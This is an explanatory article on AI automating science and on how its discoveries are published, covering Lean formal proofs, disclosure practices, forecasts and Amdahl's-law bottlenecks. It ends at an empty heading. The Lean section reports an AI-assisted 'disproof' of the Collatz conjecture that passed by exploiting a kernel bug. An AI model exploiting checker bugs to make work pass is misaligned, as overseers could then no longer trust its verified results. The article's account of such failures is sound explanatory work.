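# Automation of scientific research by AI and the publication of its discoveries

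## What it means for AI to do research, and how results reach the public

Automating scientific research means having machines, today mostly AI systems, do work that scientists have done themselves, such as reading the literature, proposing explanations, running experiments and proving theorems. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces the field to DENDRAL, a 1960s Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data. For decades such programs did narrow tasks. By late 2026, general-purpose models were producing results that experts had tried and failed to obtain. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

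Forecasters disagree about when AI will do most scientific work, partly because they define "doing most scientific work" differently. People also disagree about what will happen to the discoveries. The leading companies use internal models that they have not released, and a result from one of these models reaches the public only if the company decides to publish it.

### The steps of a research project

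An experimental project usually starts with a question. The researcher forms a hypothesis, designs and runs tests that could show it to be wrong, analyses the data, checks the conclusion and writes it up. In practice the order is looser, and researchers often return to the hypothesis after a failed test.

Ross King and colleagues built a robot, Adam, that went through much of this sequence in the 2000s. The team gave it the question of which genes encode the enzymes for certain chemical reactions in yeast. Biologists knew these enzymes had to exist but had not identified the genes. Adam stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic, with each hypothesis pairing a gene with an enzyme. If a pairing is right, a yeast strain that lacks the gene should respond differently from normal yeast when certain nutrients are added to its medium. Adam chose the experiments that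 would best distinguish between the hypotheses, and its laboratory robotics grew the cultures and measured them. It then interpreted the growth data, updated the probability of each hypothesis and chose the next experiments. Before publishing in 2009, the team repeated experiments by hand to confirm Adam's conclusions and wrote the paper themselves.

In *A new golden age of discovery*, an essay from Google DeepMind, Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) put problem selection first among the ingredients of a successful AI project. They look for problems with a huge space of possible solutions, plenty of data and a clear measure of success, and they warn that a problem that is too hard gives too little signal to make progress. Successes on problems that people chose this way are weaker evidence of what AI can do in the rest of science.

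Mathematics has similar steps, with proof in place of experiment. In either case, *automated research* here means that an AI system carries out the steps from question to checked result with little human work.

### Degrees of automation

"AI will automate science" can refer to at least four different situations.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people still do | What would show that it had arrived |
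|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Calculations and searches on request | Everything else | Ordinary use of scientific software |
| AI doing single tasks | One bounded job, such as predicting a protein's shape | Choose the job, supply the data, interpret the answer | A system that does that job as well as specialists |
| AI doing most research work | The greater part of the tasks that scientists now do for pay | The remaining tasks, often including goals and final checks | A count across the whole profession |
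| AI needing no human | Everything, including the choice of problem | Nothing that the research depends on | Whole research programmes that run without people |

King uses a finer scale with six levels. Level 0 is an ordinary computational tool, and level 1 is a system that performs single tasks. Level 2 systems link several tasks but need frequent human approval, level 3 systems run their own experiments within a fixed question, and level 4 systems manage a research programme within a broad domain. Level 5 systems find important problems and pursue them without human intervention.

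King's scale grades individual systems, whereas "most research work" is a share of what a whole profession does, so a system's level doesn't determine how much of the research AI does. Adam reached level 3 by running its own experiments within a fixed question, but in 2009 people still did almost all of the world's biology. Conversely, thousands of systems at level 1 or 2 might take over most of the hours that scientists now work, even if none of these systems could run a project alone.

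Systems also differ in what they lack. Robin, a team of AI agents from the research organisation FutureHouse, searched for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, reports that Robin analysed hundreds of papers in about 30 minutes, a task estimated to take 294 hours of human work, and identified two candidate drugs that gave encouraging results in laboratory tests outside the body. Robin has no fully automated laboratory, so people still had to carry out the experiments to test its hypotheses. Adam had such a laboratory, but worked only in a narrow domain that people had defined in advance.

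*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes carrying out research from having the authority to validate it. At the middle of its five levels, the AI system does substantial parts of the work, while people still verify, accept and answer for the result. A forecast that AI will do most research work could therefore come true while humans check everything. If results are proposed faster than anyone can test them, testing becomes a *validation bottleneck* that limits progress. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap from a network of researchers, argues that the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust is holding autonomous science back today, rather than a lack of ability.

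A predicted date for one degree of automation therefore does not apply to another. For instance, the Nobel Turing Challenge aims to develop AI systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and King thinks progress is ahead of schedule. But a system could meet that goal in a single field, on problems that people chose. Its success would be little evidence of when AI will do most of the work in ecology or clinical medicine, and no evidence of whether AI could do research without people.

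### Publication, credit and Merton's norm

Scientists make most discoveries public in papers. Many first post a preprint, a manuscript that anyone can read online before a journal has assessed it. The journal's editor then sends the paper to a few specialists, who look for errors, judge its importance and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. This process, called peer review, commonly takes months. Reviewers seldom repeat an experiment, so their approval means that they found the result credible but usually not that they confirmed it.

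Journals rarely pay authors for research papers. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why scientists publish anyway in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He argued that findings are a product of social collaboration and belong to the community, a norm he called "communism" in the sense of common ownership, and that discoverers keep only a claim to recognition and esteem. Since recognition depends on publication, both the norm and self-interest discourage secrecy.

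The same arrangement explains why scientists fight over who was first. Isaac Newton worked out the calculus in the 1660s but published little of it for decades. Gottfried Leibniz developed it separately and published in 1684, and their dispute over priority continued after Leibniz's death. This was *independent rediscovery*, in which someone finds a result without having heard of it from the first discoverer. Many such disputes are driven by the fear of *scooping*, in which one group publishes a result while others are already working on it. In *Ownership Rights in Science*, an essay on intellectual property among scientists, Garfield describes the hope of acclaim for a major breakthrough as a powerful motive.

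Merton inferred the norm from what scientists profess and what makes them indignant, so it is a standard rather than a description of how they always behave. The Embassy of Good Science's *Mertonian norms* points to discoveries that sit behind paywalls or never appear, and lists secrecy among the "counter-norms" of actual research, citing Ian Mitroff's study of scientists who worked on the Apollo moon programme. The incentive is also limited to people whose careers depend on credit. A company that earns its money by selling access to a model needs credit less, though its researchers may want it as much as anyone.

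### Formal proof in Lean

In mathematics, a computer can now take over one part of the reviewer's job, the search for errors. In a *formal proof*, the author writes every step in a language that a program can check against the basic rules of logic. The most popular such language among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Translating a proof into such a language used to be slow. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

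Lean checks each proof with a small core program called the kernel. If the kernel works correctly, any theorem it accepts follows from the definitions and axioms in the code. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the official manual, The Lean Language Reference, states that Lean cannot check whether the theorem statement is the one the author intended.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right but are false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts those lines as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it could pass. A mistake that made a statement too easy would be worse,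 because there might then be a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

An expert can spot the zero at a glance, but other statements take far more reading. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully. Sometimes the code does not state the paper's main result at all. This was true for about 38 of 290 AI-generated theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, though OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated every main result.

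The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited an error in Lean's kernel and also passed a week-old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated error there. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. They have since added checkers that come with a proof of their own soundness, the first of which Claude wrote under close human supervision. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and bugs could remain in the software that compiles and runs the checker (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not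 yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through all of these tests. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, including the verified ones, accepted the proof. These tests settle whether the theorem is true, but they don't give mathematicians an explanation they could learn from, and the communities said they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. Lean also doesn't help much outside mathematics, because a proof can't show, for example, that a drug works in patients.

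### Routes that limit publication

Scientists and companies have several established ways to publish less, or later, than Merton's norm asks.

To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. In return, the inventor can stop others from making or selling it, usually for 20 years from the filing date. Anyone may read a patent, so patents limit use more than knowledge, although inventors often don't disclose their inventions until they have filed. A mathematical theorem as such cannot be patented.

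The owner of a trade secret, by contrast, discloses nothing. The law punishes theft or breach of confidence for as long as the owner takes reasonable care to keep the secret. This protection has no time limit, but it does not cover independent discovery, so the owner loses the advantage if a rival honestly finds the same thing.

Classification is secrecy ordered by a government, with criminal penalties for those who break it. It can apply to private inventors, since a 1951 law allows the United States to order an applicant to keep a patent application secret. It can also hide a discovery from the people most interested in it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found the encryption method that three academics rediscovered and published in 1977 as RSA. GCHQ did not acknowledge Cocks's work until 1997.

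In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the program's maker first and the public later, so that a repair exists before attackers learn of the flaw. A deadline keeps the maker from stalling. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Finders also have to judge how far a repair must have progressed before they publish. When *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) described a flaw in Lean that made a nonsensical proof look valid, the fix was in a test release, but all stable versions up to 4.33.1 still had the flaw.

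### Open publication, staged disclosure and withholding

These practices leave a discoverer with three broad ways of handling a result.

*Open publication* means making a result public with enough of its method for others to check and build on it. For example, Alpöge released the complete Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, and outsiders had verified it by the next day.

*Staged disclosure* means showing a result first to selected experts or governments and publishing it later, in whole or in part. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw that could have let attackers send people to false websites. The flaw was in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kaminsky told the main software makers in private, and they released fixes together in July. He planned to hold back the technical details until a conference in August, but other researchers worked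 out the flaw, and the details leaked about two weeks after the fixes were released.

*Withholding* means keeping a result secret with no set date for release. The motive may be profit, national advantage or fear of an *information hazard*, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Sometimes the motive is none of these. Merton gives the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished, perhaps out of modesty. His notebooks held early versions of Coulomb's law and Ohm's law. James Clerk Maxwell published Cavendish's electrical papers in 1879, long after Coulomb and Ohm had discovered the laws independently.

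## The view that AI will do most research within a few years

Some forecasters expect AI to do most research work within a few years. The sooner this happens, the more discoveries will depend on a company's choice to publish, delay or withhold them. These forecasters argue mainly from one field, AI research itself. AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, and better systems will do more of it. They argue that once a system can replace AI researchers, systems that can replace other scientists should follow soon.

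This view gained ground in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had studied Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI's own help was by then the main reason. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, alarmed many readers by concluding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year." Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. She compared the help that Anthropic's staff get from AI to a "time warp bubble" in which they live through ten days for every day outside.

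Four days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its forecast dates earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the acceleration "very unexpected". Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The group wants an industry-wide pause, so it doesn't share the motive that companies selling AI have to promise fast progress.

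### Current forecasts

The forecasts below concern different events. The tracker in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots the dates predicted by 15 forecasters, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the forecasting site Metaculus. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the METR study, including interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's.

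| Forecaster | Date made | What would have to happen | Central date | Range or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | No single median | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
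| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Same as the first row | End of 2028 | 50% chance before 2029 |
| Patel, in Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None given |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None given |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal, with no odds attached |
| FutureSearch, including Metaculus | April 2026 | AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people | One median per forecaster, none pooled | The chart's axis runs from 2026 to 2046 |

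None of these is a forecast that AI will do most research work. The white-collar forecast comes closest, since it would cover reading, theorising, analysis and writing, but scientists are also paid to work at the bench and in the field. It is also a forecast of what AI could do, and laboratories might take years to adopt it. The AI Futures dates also rest on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development.

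### How earlier forecasts fared

The best-known short-timeline forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment published in February, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on a benchmark of software repairs, but the best model reached 74.5%. It had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. By August, with more data, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70–90% of the prediction. It also listed predictions that had failed outright, such as a Chinese government drive to merge the country's AI projects.

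In November the same group judged that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, although in February that contribution had been one of the measures lagging behind. Either it grew very quickly in the meantime or the earlier estimates were poor, and in both cases a forecast based on it should have wide error bars.

Most other forecasters expected too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. Only the company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only modestly. What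 they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November.

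OpenAI's goals are harder to assess. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was aiming for an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and conceded that it might fail. He set no numerical test for an "intern". The models of September 2026 qualified if an intern need only complete well-specified coding and mathematics tasks, but data from inside OpenAI, described below, give reason to doubt that they could do the messier work that a research team actually assigns.

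Past underestimates don't justify simply picking an earlier date, because forecasters have already reacted to them. FutureSearch found that several forecasters and the Metaculus community moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The tracker's author adds that people who reason well from evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision.

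### How METR measures time horizons

Many of these forecasts draw on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it. They first timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software and AI engineering, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. In one form the curve is

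P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A stricter standard gives a shorter horizon: if β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. The horizon says nothing about how long the AI itself takes, which may be minutes.

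By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even an expanded set as nearly saturated. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then added much longer tasks. Based on these, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

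Cotra's own forecasts show how noisy the measure is. In January 2026, her median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) said that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure was close to her original median, though it was based on a different set of tasks.

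### Extending the trend to a month and a year of work

If the trend continues from 27 hours, the horizon after *m* months is 27 × 2^(m/3.6) hours. It would reach a work-month of about 167 hours after log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months, in September 2027. It would reach a work-year of 2,000 hours after log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. AI systems would then complete a year-long software project on half their attempts.

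If a system succeeds half the time and a computer can check its answers, a developer can run it five times and expect at least one success in about 97% of cases, provided the failures are independent. The same success rate is of little use when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Ten such steps in a row, with no checks between them, would all succeed about once in a thousand tries.

The doubling time is the most important assumption. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. At one doubling every seven months, they would reach a work-month in about 18 months and a work-year in about 43, around mid-2030. Errors in the starting point matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that a systematic error could move the horizons by a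 factor of 2.3 either way. That would shift both dates by only about four months. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every variation. The true trend could still be different if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks.

Each doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Models therefore needed little improvement to get from one to the other, which makes early progress look greater than it was. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time, as METR's method assumes. It is unknown whether this continues up to a work-year, because METR would need tasks of that length to test it.

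The largest doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from models' benchmark scores with data on how the same models perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay both dates calculated above by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case no fixed delay would be enough.

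### How AI could speed up AI research

The time-horizon trend could also steepen if AI speeds up the research that produces it. The evidence for this comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used an internal index that combines many test scores. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the index before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the AI Futures figure that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

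Outsiders cannot check the key step because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers.

Cotra worked out how much AI must be helping the researchers if the estimate is right. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and researchers improve only the methods. If better methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of all progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, a range Cotra widens to 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the pace of discovery grows only with the square root of labour, so this speed-up requires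 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. The agreement is suggestive, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and the result depends heavily on weighting labour and computing power equally.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating is a separate question. Davidson (2026) describes a loop in *Updates from METR report*: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. In a simple version, a 1% rise in capability adds *a*% to labour, 1% more labour adds *b*% to effort, and 1% more accumulated effort adds *c*% to capability. If *a* × *b* × *c* is greater than 1, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with a fixed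 stock of computers. If the product is less than 1, the loop still adds to progress, but growth slows. Cotra's equal weights amount to *b* = 0.5, so *a* × *c* would have to exceed 2 for progress to keep accelerating.

Tom Davidson raised his estimate of *a* sharply after METR's study, because a moderate gain in capability had brought a large gain in labour. He raised his estimate of *c* slightly and changed his estimate of *b* least. Progress had roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which counts against the strictest bottleneck theories. But he thinks that a shortage could still occur later and that runaway progress is far from inevitable.

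The doubling may have another explanation. The writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These are trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that jump. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain later. A one-off gain would produce a steeper straight line, whereas a feedback loop would produce a line that keeps bending upwards. On the sparse public data, nostalgebraist sees roughly a straight line.

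This would weaken the case for runaway progress more than the case for early dates. Lifland and colleagues get an automated AI researcher by the end of 2027 by assuming only that progress continues at its recent pace. Their other methods give fairly similar dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several use the same METR estimate or figures that Anthropic reported about itself, so they can all be wrong together.

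### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second company published evidence of acceleration on November 22. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its *loss* on a text is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. The exponential of the loss, called *perplexity*, can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

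In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code. He accepted that competitors would learn where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were worth it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to a fall in perplexity from 2.7 options to 2.1. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

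*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The drop from 0.76 to OpenAI's window would take roughly five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

A lot therefore depends on why the line bends. In a widely read comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The shape of the curve fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Catching up would produce a steep fall that later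 levels off, so another year or two of data should help distinguish it from a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend comes from the way OpenAI measured loss, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Even if the bend is real, it does not mean that AI is becoming useful seven times as fast. Models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their loss barely moved, because the gains came from later training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Broad capability indexes did not break their trend when the loss did. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models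 differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss on single predictions doesn't capture.

### From AI research to other sciences

Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, it would still have to take over chemistry, ecology and history, and the argument is weakest here. AI research is unusually easy to automate because the experiments run on computers and a test score soon shows whether an idea worked, which is the kind of feedback reinforcement learning needs.

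The research group Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's November tests, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results come from the same period in which AI was proving famous theorems, and they concern skills that most sciences use every day, designing good tests and judging arguments.

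Those who expect rapid automation can answer that AI research can itself produce better ways of learning from scarce or slow feedback. A company with thousands of AI researchers could set them to work on the missing skills. The AI Futures forecasts seem to assume this, since they give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, within months of the automated AI researcher. There is also some evidence that AI's judgment is improving. Kinniment and colleagues found progress on tasks that are hard to score, and the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions, though that test used questions with checkable answers.

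People who hold this view can also cite mathematics. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and the gap turned out to be small. But a proof, unlike an ecologist's choice of which forest to study for ten years, can be checked without knowing how anyone found it, so one would expect the gap to close first in mathematics.

The reply is therefore most convincing for work that scientists do at a desk. Better learning methods could plausibly bring AI to expert level at reviewing evidence, building theories and planning studies in any field, though nobody has yet shown that they will do so within months. Better methods would not by themselves make cells grow or patients recover faster, so even if there were an automated AI researcher in 2027, we could not predict from that when experimental science would be automated.

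## The view that it will take longer

People who expect later dates usually accept that AI will keep improving at desk work. But they argue that better reasoning does little to shorten some steps in research, and that these steps will limit the overall pace once AI has sped up everything else. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) takes a mild form of this view. It agrees that AI is transforming science but is "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of the changes that company leaders predict. One of its examples is Dario Amodei's estimate that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into five to ten. The share of research that AI would have to take over can be calculated from this tenfold speed-up.

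### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 80 spent on reading, planning, coding, analysis and writing, and 20 on laboratory work. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, that part shrinks to 0.8 weeks, but the whole project still takes 20.8 weeks, a speed-up of about 4.8 times. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 weeks of laboratory work, so the speed-up cannot exceed five times.

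Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied this reasoning to computers with many processors in 1967. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest is unchanged, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the original time that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
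| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Making AI faster soon adds little. In the example, going from 100 to 1,000 times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 4.8 to just under 5, whereas halving the laboratory time raises it to 9.3. Amodei's tenfold speed-up would require AI to do about 91% of the original work 100 times faster. Raising the limit requires shortening the slow part, with machines that run experiments, faster tests, or predictions good enough to make some experiments unnecessary.

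Present gains are far below these limits. In *AI in Science*, a survey for Google by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), over 600 scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. In a 45-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. They warn that gains in a few tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. However, 98% of their respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, though these respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers and so are unlikely to be sceptical of AI.

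AI research has slow steps too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers must manage ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm is really better. It cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that six years' worth of AI progress would soon happen in two. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, though according to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for a factor of 1.7, Amdahl's law implies that it has sped up at least 41% of the work. The slow steps have not prevented a speed-up at Anthropic, but this doesn't show how large a speed-up they allow.

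The law describes a single project whose steps happen in sequence. A laboratory that runs ten projects at once makes more discoveries a year, even if each project takes as long as before. The law also limits the speed of science more than the date of automation. An AI system that did 80% of the work in every project would already be doing most research work, even if growing cells took as long as before. A case for later dates depends on steps that AI cannot do at all, and the best candidates are laboratory skill and judgment.

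### Experiments and trials that take fixed time

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, concludes that for much of science, "the lab sets the pace." Cell lines need time to grow and chemical reactions to finish. A trial of whether a cancer drug improves five-year survival takes at least five years.

The Covid-19 vaccines are a good test of how far people can shorten such waits. In January 2020 Moderna and US government scientists settled on a vaccine design within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. An AI system that had produced the design instantly would have saved less than a week out of about eleven months.

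But eleven months was very fast, since vaccines had usually taken years. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Moderna's main trial enrolled about 30,000 volunteers. The analysis had to wait for a certain number of infections, so more volunteers meant an earlier answer. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose, and more volunteers couldn't shorten that. Running experiments in parallel therefore helps when researchers are waiting for enough cases, but not when they are waiting for a body to respond or need the result of one experiment to design the next.

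Simulation can remove some experiments altogether. By 2020, half a century of laboratory work had determined the shapes of about 170,000 proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since helped to predict more than 200 million, shortening the slow part of the research, in Amdahl's terms. Iyer and a fellow research assistant point out in *Does AI speed up research?* that AlphaFold made it much easier to tell which proteins were worth making, but did not change how biologists make them in the laboratory.

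AlphaFold learned from those 170,000 measured structures, and nobody has a comparable record of how whole patients respond to new drugs. Simulations of people face the same problem. Iyer describes AI agents built from interviews with 1,052 people, which reproduced the people's answers to a social survey about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That is useful for piloting a questionnaire, but it is much weaker evidence that such agents could predict how a country would react to a new tax over five years.

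### Tacit laboratory skill

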